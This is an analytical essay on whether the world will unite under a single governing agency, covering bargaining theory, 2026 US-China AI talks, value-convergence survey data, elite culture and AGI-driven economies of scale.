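Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over ten years.

States could handle some dangers of this kind without a world authority. If individuals could easily build bombs, the main need would be for extremely effective policing inside each country. A world authority would matter if some states refused to provide it, since one unpoliced country could endanger all the others. It would matter most if there were what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", a weapon that lets whoever attacks first win without suffering retaliation. Every state would be tempted to attack, although all would be better off if none did. A world authority could order states to dismantle the weapon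 and could send inspectors to check. It might also keep its own arsenal in case any state cheated.

An authority able to prevent wars between great powers and suppress arms races would be very close to a singleton, even if it left states alone on most other matters, though Bostrom does not say it would be one. He adds that a single dominant superpower would also serve the purpose. A vulnerable world is therefore a reason to expect conquest as well as agreement.

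The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what civilisation would need to avoid devastation, and states might not provide it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

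The Cold War is discouraging evidence about whether shared danger leads states to agree. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and by Bostrom's account they could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up most of their weapons. Yet after decades of effort they had agreed to only limited cuts. A greater danger might make states more willing to agree, but a more dangerous weapon might also be more tempting to keep.

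States might also run out of time to agree. Negotiations can last decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind, but a new weapon might leave them only months. In some cases governments could not explain the danger publicly without teaching people how to cause it. It might therefore take a catastrophe to persuade every state, and by then it could be too late to save their civilisation. If the catastrophe did not kill everyone, the survivors or their descendants would probably rediscover the same technology and face the same choice, but they could learn from what had happened.

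### Why good agreements fail

States that recognise a shared danger can still fail to agree, even if an agreement would leave all of them better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains how, starting from the fact that war destroys things both sides could have shared.

Suppose two countries are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. For each country, war is worth

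0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

so both would prefer any split between $31 and $69 to fighting. More generally, if country A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to the two countries are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range always exists if the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

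Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is private information. If each country in the example feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. They could try to correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. In one version of Fearon's model, a country can announce anything it likes before the bargaining without penalty, but its rival learns nothing useful from the announcement and the risk of war stays the same.

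Japan and Russia had this problem in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack to prove them would have made the plan less likely to work.

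The other reason is that a country may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain. Suppose the two countries will divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets all the money still to come. Country A has a 50% chance of winning this year, which will rise to 90% next year and stay there. For country B, fighting now is worth

0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480

Both countries would prefer an even split every year, which would give B $500, to war. But next year B could expect only 0.1 × $900 − $20 = $70 from fighting, so A could force it to accept a total of $70 for the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B all of the first year's $100, B would get only $170 in total. B therefore attacks now, although both countries know each other's strength perfectly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this kind of problem creates a significant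 risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

Handing over a source of power has the same effect. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. A state asked to surrender its nuclear weapons to a world authority would face the Finns' problem on a far larger scale. The authority's founding treaty might guarantee the state's rights, but once the state had disarmed, only the authority could enforce them.

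### Tools that could make promises hold

Better technology might weaken both causes of failure. Assadi suggests that AI assistants could help leaders with complicated negotiations. Cryptography might help with private information. For example, the United States may find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing details that make them easier to destroy. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a future version might let a government prove that its forces would survive while keeping those details secret.

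A reliable lie detector might show how determined a leader is, which cryptography cannot do. Current lie detectors are poor, and Assadi warns that technology could help deceivers more than those trying to catch them. Even a perfect lie detector would have limited value for a permanent agreement, because a president who sincerely intends to keep a treaty might be succeeded by one who does not.

Surveillance could make it easier to check that a state had disarmed. But Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might just as easily make conflict between states worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

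States could make their promises binding by staking money on them. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if they broke the rules. Assadi suggests doing the same for peace treaties, perhaps with cryptographic systems holding the money. This could work when cheating brings a modest gain, but it would be much less useful against a state that expected to dominate the world by cheating, because no deposit would be worth as much.

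Rivals might instead build machines to enforce their treaty, which Assadi calls "treaty bots". Each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult this could be. Entrants wrote software to verify an imaginary disarmament treaty by comparing an object with a known warhead and reporting only whether they matched. The software had to look legitimate to expert judges but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have dismantled fakes and kept its weapons.

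An advanced AI might run a treaty more reliably than human officials, since nobody could bribe it and it would never retire. Some futurists expect AGIs to prove their intentions to each other by sharing their code. Assadi doubts this, because if AGIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be almost as hard for them to understand as our brains are for us.

Even a trustworthy treaty-enforcing machine would need enough power to stop the states that built it from breaking their agreements. If it could hold the United States and China to every important agreement, and neither could switch it off, they would together have created a singleton. A machine that could enforce only a ban on one weapon might leave them rivals in everything else.

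### How far the great powers bound themselves in 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose consent would matter most, agreed in 2026 to very little of what a single authority would require. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Huizhong Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

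In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The incident channel could reduce the danger from private information. If an American AI system accidentally disrupted Chinese networks, both governments would want China to know that it was not an attack. Talking is most useful when both sides want the same outcome, as they would here. However, a real attacker could also claim that the disruption was an accident.

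The reported terms do little to hold either country to its commitments, because they include no inspections and no penalty for breaking a promise. The Shenzhen pledge would be especially hard to verify, since a weapons system might wait for human approval during every peacetime exercise, and a software update could remove that step on the first day of a war. These agreements are only weak evidence against a world authority in the distant future, because governments may bind themselves more tightly when the danger is more obvious. They do show that the two countries can discuss superintelligence at the highest level without accepting any limit that the other could enforce.

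### Alliances that nobody can leave

Bostrom described how binding agreements could produce a singleton during a war. In his scenario, advanced beings fight over resources and form alliances. Human allies can change sides, or fall out after they win, but these beings can use mind-scanning and motivation control to bind themselves permanently. Rival coalitions bid for the support of those who have not yet joined, and even weaker beings can exchange their support for guaranteed protection. Once one coalition wins, its members cannot leave and no outsider can resist it. Bostrom called the result "a kind of singleton".

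The story assumes that one coalition wins. If two coalitions formed and neither could defeat the other, permanent loyalty might keep the world divided, because neither side could ever win over the other's members. The ability to make unbreakable promises could therefore produce a lasting multipolar world as easily as a singleton.

It is also puzzling why beings with this power would fight at all. They could commit to a peace treaty before the war, which would remove the inability to commit as a cause and leave only private information, the other of Fearon's two causes. Bostrom himself called the war a "costly and risky detour" and thought they could reach the result more directly by creating a singleton in advance.

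Today's states cannot make promises of this kind. A leader who underwent the procedure might be bound for life, but a successor would not be, and a legislature can repeal a law that its predecessor called permanent. The scenario is more plausible for digital minds that never die than for governments that change every few years.

### Cooperation without a singleton

The most serious objection to the agreement route is that these tools could also make a singleton unnecessary. If states could verify and enforce each other's promises, they might use treaties to ban dangerous technologies one at a time, without creating an authority above themselves.

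In Assadi's model, a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition decides the world's direction. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had such an advantage until farming peoples had ships good enough to reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least

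P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these probabilities is 70%. The chance that all three conditions are absent is then about 34%. The chance of a world government is 30%, and the chance that coordination or defence keeps competition under control without one is about 36%. On these figures, there is no world government in more than half of the futures where something could control competition. Someone can therefore believe that humanity will probably solve its worst coordination problems and still doubt the singleton hypothesis.

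There is good evidence that groups can cooperate without a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can protect a shared resource without the state, contrary to the ecologist Garrett Hardin's assumption that the state had to manage it or enforce private property. The fishers of Alanya policed their own rota, and farmers in Switzerland and Japan have shared common land for centuries without relying on the state. Among states, the campaign to protect the ozone layer succeeded without a world authority.

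These successes are less reassuring about the most dangerous technologies. A fisher who took another boat's place at Alanya gained one day's catch, and the others could respond the next morning. A country that secretly produced CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly, which gave everyone else time to find out. This kind of cooperation depends on victims being able to respond to cheating. Fearon compares some military rivalries to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Promising to punish betrayal later does not help, because the victim will be dead. A technology that made one betrayal decisive would create the same problem between states.

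Treaties could still deal with such technologies if inspectors, or treaty machines, could stop a cheater before the decisive moment. The world might then have one powerful enforcement body for engineered diseases, another for advanced AI and a third for weapons in orbit. Each would be supreme only in its own field, so none would rule the world. But their fields could overlap, for instance if an AI laboratory were designing diseases. States would then need an arbiter to settle disputes between the bodies, and if its rulings bound everyone, the states would have gradually created a singleton without intending to. This outcome becomes more likely as the number of dangerous technologies grows and as those technologies depend more closely on one another.

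### Restraint instead of a world state

Deudney designed his regime of vetoes over weapons of mass destruction to avoid this final step. He was responding to the "nuclear one-worlders", thinkers who believed that the atomic bomb had made a divided world untenable. One of them, James Burnham, argued in 1947 that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that controlled every nuclear weapon.

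Deudney agreed that nuclear weapons had made anarchy too dangerous, but he didn't think concentrating them in a world state was the best protection. According to Jebari and Adler, he would demobilise the weapons, slow down their use and divide control over them. Every state, including the strongest, would depend on this arrangement for its security.

This arrangement avoids much of the commitment problem, since no state would have to hand all its power to a new authority. It would work best for weapons that are already known and hard to hide. States would also need a way to bring new kinds of weapons under the system. If every state had to consent, a state with a new weapon could refuse and keep its advantage. If the other states could impose controls on it, the system could give orders as well as block them, and would start to become the central authority that Deudney wanted to avoid.

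### Do theories of international relations predict unity?

Deudney's proposal is one of several paths Jebari and Adler use to argue that some world system of governance is likely. They draw on the three best-known schools of international relations. Realists hold that anarchy forces states to put security and survival first. Constructivists think that ideas people have created together, such as honour and recognition, shape how states behave. Liberals put more weight on trade, democracy and international institutions. Jebari and Adler argue that each school contains a route to a different form of unified governance.

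| School and example | What drives unification | Expected result | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism: Burnham | Fear of nuclear destruction | World empire with all nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Realism: Deudney | Fear of nuclear destruction | Shared control over the use of weapons | No, unless it can also give orders |
| Constructivism: Wendt | The struggle for recognition | World state | Yes, if secure |
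| Liberalism: several theorists | Trade, institutions and democracy | Union of sovereign states | No, while members can leave |

Each school offers a route to unity, but that does not mean each predicts it. Mearsheimer is a realist too, and he thinks that institutions are mostly tools of powerful states and that other states will not peacefully surrender their independence to them. Jebari and Adler reply only that liberals dispute this. The schools also disagree about what motivates states, so their forecasts cannot simply be combined. If liberals are right that trade and institutions can make war almost impossible without a world state, Burnham was wrong to think that the only alternative to empire was destruction.

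The liberal route fits recent history best but gives the least support to the singleton hypothesis. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions make agreements easier to negotiate and give states better information about each other. Because institutions are harder to create than to maintain, states have reason to keep them even after the power that led their creation has declined. This explains how institutions can survive without a higher authority to enforce their rules, and gives little reason to expect that such an authority will emerge.

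Trade may have a similar effect. If it raised the cost of war in Fearon's first example from $20 to $40 for each side, the two countries would accept any split between $11 and $89 rather than fight. The wider range makes peace easier but does not create an authority. Trade also gives states a way to hurt each other. Wu reported that China cut its supply of rare earths, metals used in many advanced products, after the United States raised tariffs in 2025.

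If democracy eventually spread to every country, states might trust one another enough to disarm. They would then find it easier to accept a common authority, because they would have less to fear from one another and smaller armies to give up. But they would also have less reason to create one, because the danger of war that was supposed to motivate them would have largely gone.

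## Could shared values unite the world without conquest or treaty?

If every government already had the same goals, none would need to conquer the others or bind them by treaty. Bostrom described two ways a singleton might arise from such agreement. One, which he called "convergent evolution", is that sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might arrive at fundamentally the same values or goals. The other is that a single moral code might spread across the world because its followers treat one another better than they treat everyone else.

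Value convergence is the process by which separate agents or cultures come to hold the same basic goals. It changes what people want, whereas a moral code can leave selfish people just as selfish, because it works by making it in their interest to obey.

### A code that rewards its followers

A simple model shows when it would pay. Following the code has a cost, c, perhaps because followers must keep promises they would rather break. In return, followers do favours for anyone they recognise as one of their own, and these would be worth b to a person if everybody followed the code and never failed to recognise a fellow follower. If only a share s of the population follows it, and they recognise a fellow follower with probability m, joining pays when

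m × b × s > c

With an accuracy of 0.6, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, the threshold is s = 3 / (0.6 × 10), or half the population. If 40% follow the code, a newcomer can expect favours worth 2.4, less than the cost of 3, and stays out. Existing followers have the same reason to leave, so the code dies out. If 60% follow it, a newcomer can expect 3.6 and joins, which makes joining more attractive to everyone else.

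Better monitoring lowers the threshold. At an accuracy of 0.9 a third of the population is enough, while at 0.3 joining never pays, even if everyone else has joined. But this version of the model assumes that followers never mistake an outsider for one of their own. If they do so with probability f, a hypocrite collects favours without paying the cost, and the condition becomes

(m − f) × b × s > c

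The code depends as much on detecting hypocrites as on recognising genuine followers. An error rate of 0.1 raises the threshold from 50% to 60% of the population, and at 0.3 no number of followers is enough.

A code could start small if its first followers dealt mostly with each other, because each follower's gains depend on the share of followers among the people they meet. This also allows two codes to survive side by side, which counts against the singleton hypothesis. Suppose half the world follows one code, half follows another, and each half has 90% of its dealings with its own side. A person who stays loyal can expect favours worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 = 5.4, compared with 0.6 for a person who switches, so neither code spreads any further.

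Another difficulty is that the country a singleton most needs to include might have the least reason to join. A superpower that makes most of what it needs might value everyone's favours at only 4, so even after the rest of the world had joined, it would gain 2.4 by joining and give up 3.

Some of the best-known moral changes spread because a strong state demanded them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of polygamy, once a defining practice of the Mormon Church. The US government pressed the Church to end it, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain likewise pressed many countries into giving up slave trading. Outward conformity can evidently turn into sincere belief, but both changes came from pressure by an already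 powerful state rather than from favours exchanged among equals.

Bostrom counted a universal moral code as a singleton only if it was prescriptive enough to make world society as a whole act in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A rule against lying and stealing would not be enough, because it gives people no way to decide whether to ban a new weapon. A code that required everyone to obey a world vote could be enough, but the result would look much like a world government with unusually loyal citizens.

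### Similar goals and shared goals

Two rulers who each want to rule the world have very similar values, but they will fight because each wants a different person in charge. If both instead want nobody to go hungry, they want the same outcome, and neither loses anything if the other brings it about.

Assadi illustrates the difference with a socialist and a conservative who each want to educate the public by handing out political literature. They won't work together, although both are generous and enjoy the same hobby. Two socialists could share the printing costs and distribute more than they could separately. Assadi notes that there is no collective action problem in the strict sense if every member of a group gains exactly what the group gains.

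Many ordinary values refer to the person who holds them. As Forethought points out, people care much more about whether they themselves starve than about starvation in general. The same goes for loyalty to one's own family, country or faith. If every nation became equally patriotic, a survey would show that their values had converged, but the risk of war might rise.

Powers with the same goals could still come into conflict if their beliefs differ. Two powers might both care only about preventing human extinction, but one thinks advanced AI is the best defence against engineered diseases, while the other thinks it is the most likely cause of extinction. The more committed each is to this goal, the further it may go to stop the other. To unite, they would also need to know that they shared the goal. This brings back the problem of private information, because a power that wanted to rule would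 claim to want only humanity's survival.

Agents with the same goals and beliefs still need a means of acting together. Suppose ten governments have two equally good plans for stopping a pandemic, and each plan fails unless all ten adopt it. If each government picks one at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is

2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512

or about 0.2%. A single phone call might fix this, but ten governments that use phone calls to settle on one plan already have a simple decision procedure. Assadi accepts that problems with sharing information and overseeing group work could, in principle, leave the future uncoordinated even if everyone's preferences were the same.

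People with common values form a single agency only if they can also choose between plans as a group. They could set up a way of choosing far more easily than today's states could, because none of them would fear what the others might do with it. Shared values seem to remove the main obstacle to agreeing on a singleton rather than offer a separate route to one.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

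The most modest reason to expect values to converge is that many moral disputes may really be about facts. Assadi suggests that his socialist and his conservative may disagree largely because they have different ideas about what would solve social problems, in which case better social science could bring them together. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good.

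Forethought thinks this agreement is shallow, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. It may break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. For example, hedonists, who think wellbeing consists of pleasure, and people who think it consists of getting what you want both support curing diseases. But with enough technology, the hedonists' ideal life might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants left to satisfy, and the second group might consider that life worse than an ordinary one.

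A bolder argument relies on moral truth. If rational enquiry can discover moral facts, Assadi writes, future people might agree on them as they presumably will on physics. Bostrom's early idea that every superhuman AI might find the same reason not to colonise space was a version of this argument. But people don't always do what they believe is right. Many think they ought to give more to charity and don't. If moral beliefs did always motivate people, some might prefer not to learn the truth. Forethought expects a wide gap between accepting the correct morality and acting on it, because that morality, if there is one, would probably strike most people as very weird.

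If there are no moral facts, people might still converge because they start out similar and would revise their values in similar ways. Forethought responds by comparing them to two people who set off walking from the same spot. After ten metres the two will still be close together whatever direction each took, but this is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they have done so little moral reflection.

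People reflecting on their values would also have many choices to make. Two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. If there were ten such questions and they had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, their chance of agreeing on all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how far to trust their first intuitions. Superintelligent advisers would correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people might choose advisers the way politicians do, to help them pursue the views they already hold.

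Selection could make values uniform without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth may grow. If a patient group starts with 1% of all wealth and its holdings grow by 5% a year while everyone else's grow by 3%, it will own half of the total after about 240 years. But patience is compatible with almost any goal, including selfish ones, so two patient groups whose wealth grew equally fast could remain rivals indefinitely.

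Selection could make agents' values nearly identical and still leave the world divided. Assadi describes a future in which competition to settle space favours agents whose main goal is to make more copies of themselves. Each would want copies of itself rather than of the others, so they would be rivals, like the two rulers.

Greater wealth might reduce selfish conflict without changing anyone's values. Assadi's argument is that people get less and less from each extra dollar, so the rich have less to gain by fighting. Suppose a person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their wealth (w), measured in multiples of bare subsistence, and death counts as zero. The highest risk of death they would accept for an otherwise certain chance to double their wealth is

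p = ln 2 / ln(2w)

This is 23% for someone with ten times subsistence and 9% for someone with a thousand times. Assadi warns that this pattern reflects present human psychology, which could change. Some people might want galaxies as collector's items, or more monuments than a rival has. Wealth has not made today's richest people especially altruistic. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the income they could draw without reducing their fortunes.

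MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most people with power are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. A singleton requires less, since it could form around a mistaken view, or around a rough agreement whose remaining disputes were not worth a war. Their argument is therefore weaker evidence against unity than against a nearly ideal future. It does suggest that rough agreement would be fragile, because small differences in ultimate goals matter more as people become better able to pursue them. There may also be too little time to reach agreement, because people who could edit their own preferences might make their existing convictions permanent, a possibility that Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses.

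### Forty years of survey answers

Contact between cultures is the one cause of convergence that researchers can already observe on a large scale. Many twentieth-century theorists of modernisation expected trade, industry and mass media to spread Western liberal values everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using World Values Survey answers collected between 1981 and 2022 from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once.

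The researchers took the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven survey rounds and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the answers in each country and calculated how widely the national averages were spread in each round. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, meaning that countries diverged on them, and it grew most for questions about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

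Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the trend with two pairs of places. One pair, Canada and Hong Kong, is a useful comparison because both roughly doubled their GDP per person between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000.

| Question | Places compared | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia and Pakistan | 39% and 32% | 18% and 49% | Wider |
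| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia and Pakistan | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.74 and 0.15 | Wider |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada and Hong Kong | 0.49 and 0.29 | 0.74 and 0.44 | Wider |
| Is responsibility an important quality in children? | Canada and Hong Kong | 53% and 19% | 47% and 52% | Narrower |

Attitudes to homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction but ended up further apart, because Canada's changed faster. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. The shift towards permissiveness it describes is convergence only if the stricter societies are catching up.

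The divergence was modest. A country's average distance from the global median grew by about 0.003 per round on the scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. It also slowed. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. One of the first-round analyses included only 11 countries, compared with 52 in the last round, but the result held when Jackson and Medvedev limited the sample to countries that had taken part many times.

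Meanwhile, neighbouring countries' values became more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values, measured by a coefficient much like a correlation, rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Wealth was a stronger predictor throughout, at 0.59 in the seventh round, but growing richer went with more liberal values in the West and mostly did not in Asia or Africa.

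Regional convergence poses a difficulty for the singleton hypothesis because it could end in several blocs, each united by its own values, like the two moral codes that each prevailed in half the world. But the survey data cover only forty years, and the hypothesis sets no deadline. Jackson and Medvedev accept that they may have caught an unusual period after decolonisation and the Cold War. National averages also reveal little about what rulers want. The survey is evidence against the idea that globalisation is already uniting the world's values, but it is much weaker evidence about what centuries of contact or superhuman advice might do.

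### The same ministries everywhere

Institutions have become much more alike than opinions. Meyer, Boli and colleagues argued in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997) that many features of modern states come from worldwide models, which international organisations, professions and other global networks build and promote. These models cover almost every area of public life and serve aims such as equality, economic progress and human development, and the sociologists found them "often surprisingly consensual". Countries that differ greatly in wealth and history therefore set up similar institutions.

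States can adopt the same models without coming to want the same things. *The World Polity and Political Culture* explains that a state can easily adopt a model from abroad without necessarily reorganising its society or changing its people's personalities. Conforming also marks a country as modern and responsible, and can help it obtain aid and loans. *World Society and the Nation-state* lists "decoupling" among the results, meaning a gap between official policy and what the state does. For example, a government can found a human rights commission while continuing to torture prisoners.

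This mechanism resembles the self-enforcing code, in which favours go to those who appear to comply. It has the same weakness, because a donor that can't tell a working commission from one that does nothing will reward both.

More importantly, the model that countries have copied is the independent nation-state, with its own borders, government and usually its own army. If every country copied it perfectly, the world would have about two hundred states that each value their own sovereignty. Their goals would be similar in the same way as the two rulers' goals, so the spread of common institutions can strengthen the division that a singleton would have to end.

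Political institutions have also moved both towards and away from democracy. Forethought notes that most non-democracies now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. But APuZ's *Liberale Weltordnung* (2025) ("Liberal World Order"), an issue of a German political journal, reported that the share of humanity living in democracies fell from 51% in 2004 to 28% in 2024. Such shares can change sharply when researchers reclassify one very populous country, but a fall this large is hard to reconcile with steady convergence on a single political model.

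### A ruling class for the world

Robin Hanson thinks surveys of whole populations miss the people who matter most. In his 2020 Overcoming Bias post *The World Forager Elite*, he asked why competing countries so often regulate new technology in the same way. Most governments restricted nuclear power, human cloning and prediction markets in similar ways, and nearly all copied the American decision to put the radio spectrum under state control. This is puzzling because if one country gives up a useful technology, its rivals should be more eager to try it.

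Hanson attributes this to elites around the world, who talk to one another, reach a consensus and then press the authorities to follow it. A regulator who departs from the consensus takes far more blame if something goes wrong. He compares this to foragers, who gossip about a problem until they agree and then all follow the decision, because anyone who didn't would lose status. His most dramatic example is the spring of 2020, when health authorities that had planned to treat Covid-19 like earlier viruses switched within weeks to lockdowns and masks.

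Covid policies varied more than Hanson's example suggests. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020, and China was still locking down whole cities in 2022. There are also other explanations for the similarities between countries. Hanson concedes that great powers may have restricted other countries' nuclear programmes because of the link with weapons, and that the few countries able to use a new technology first tend to set rules that cautious regulators elsewhere then copy. A reader of the post argued that aviation rules mostly follow accidents, when bereaved families and their lawyers demand action, and that industries naturally move towards the best available practice.

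Hanson called this elite culture a "close substitute" for a world government in the Overcoming Bias post *Abstract Views Are Coming*. Assadi reports that Hanson also thinks separate national elites might merge into one coordinated elite and, over time, turn into a kind of world government.

Hanson described how this could happen in a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias. Families, firms, clubs and small towns usually have a single stable ruling group, while large democracies usually divide into two sides. He suggests that a community tends to move from many small groups to a few large ones, then to two rival camps, and finally to one elite coalition whose members know each other, think alike and decide who counts as "serious". The last political dispute would be about whether to let this elite rule. The process might take centuries. The elite might then care more about protecting its position than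 about improving the world, and its institutions might decay.

In *World Value Drift*, his response to Jackson and Medvedev, Hanson argued that the world's elites probably hold values much closer to those of the rich West than their populations do, and that everyone else tends to follow elites eventually. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports research consistent with the first claim, finding that more educated people across the world tend to hold values closer to those of the United States, Britain and Western Europe. The research does not show that less educated people will come to share those values.

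Sharing a culture has not stopped elites from serving rival states. Jackson and Medvedev note that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a fight against Western values, and that Chinese politicians have condemned countries that "forcibly promote" Western democracy and human rights. Graduates who run competing governments may have read the same books and still want different countries to prevail.

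A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, and Hanson's elite also lacks that power. Its main sanction is loss of status. That may stop a health official from approving human cloning, because the official gains little by defying world opinion and could lose their career, but it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. To become a singleton, the elite would need to control the armed forces of every major power, which could happen if its members came to care more about each other than about the states they run. One reason to doubt this is that Hanson himself expects internal fights to weaken when outside threats become more pressing, and a class that already ruled the whole world would have no outsiders to fear.

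## Would advanced AI systems merge into one agent or stay rivals?

Several companies or governments might develop AGI at about the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate the world. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed three ways a singleton could still form later. First, there might be a second technological leap. For example, if uploads came first, somebody might later use them to build a far more capable artificial mind, which would reopen the contest for a decisive lead. Second, groups of copied minds might work together so well that larger groups kept outcompeting smaller ones. Third, rivals might form a singleton by treaty, which AI might make easier to enforce.

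A second leap would depend on much the same things as the first, such as the size of the lead and how quickly rivals could copy the advance. Economies of scale might also unite the world, without a breakthrough or a war.

### Why companies stop growing

Large companies spread fixed costs over more customers, and two monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost instead of adding a mark-up. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees shirk, compete for promotion and hide bad news, and managers need other managers to watch them. Wu notes that selfish behaviour is harder to spot in a large organisation and that each extra layer of management delays information.

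A simple model shows how these forces limit size. Suppose each worker produces 1 unit a year, running a company at all costs F units, and coordinating n workers costs c × n² units. The output left per worker is

1 − F/n − cn

which is highest when n = √(F/c). If F is 100 and c is 0.0001, the best size is 1,000 workers, with 0.8 units left for each.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that AGI could remove most of the coordination cost. If all of a company's workers were AGIs that tried to do what its chief executive wanted, none would have a reason to shirk or mislead the others, and the company could grow far larger than any today. If output were the only concern, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy. Dai thought some countries might therefore nationalise everything productive and put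 it under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and that they would then outcompete countries that refused.

In the model, a hundredfold cut in c raises the best size to 10,000 workers and the output left per worker to 0.98. A second hundredfold cut raises them to 100,000 and 0.998. The best size is unlimited only if c falls to zero, and the gains from growing shrink long before that. After the second cut, a company of 100,000 has only about 0.8% more output left per worker than one of 10,000. Some coordination cost would probably remain, because agents that want exactly the same thing still have to exchange information and divide up the work.

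Dai's argument also applies to every country at once. If China and the United States each put their economy under one AGI, both would become more productive and neither would necessarily pull ahead. The likely result would be a few large national economies, each controlled by one AGI, unless one country started with a larger economy or better AI, or its rivals chose not to do the same. Institutions that limit company size, which commenters on Dai's essay brought up, could stop the process even earlier.

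### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a world where competition is so fierce that a 0.8% advantage, which would be trivial in most of today's markets, could be decisive. The paper is about uploads, which Shulman calls emulations and which nobody can yet make. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

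Emulations' willingness to die would make them very productive. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and focused, then start a copy from that state for each short task. After an hour or so, the employer would delete the copy and start a fresh one. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times over. The employer could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment, but some people might accept it. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere.

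The same methods could produce loyalty. A superorganism could test one saved mind exhaustively, then make any number of copies. The copies' values might change as they gained different experiences, but they would not live long enough for this to matter.

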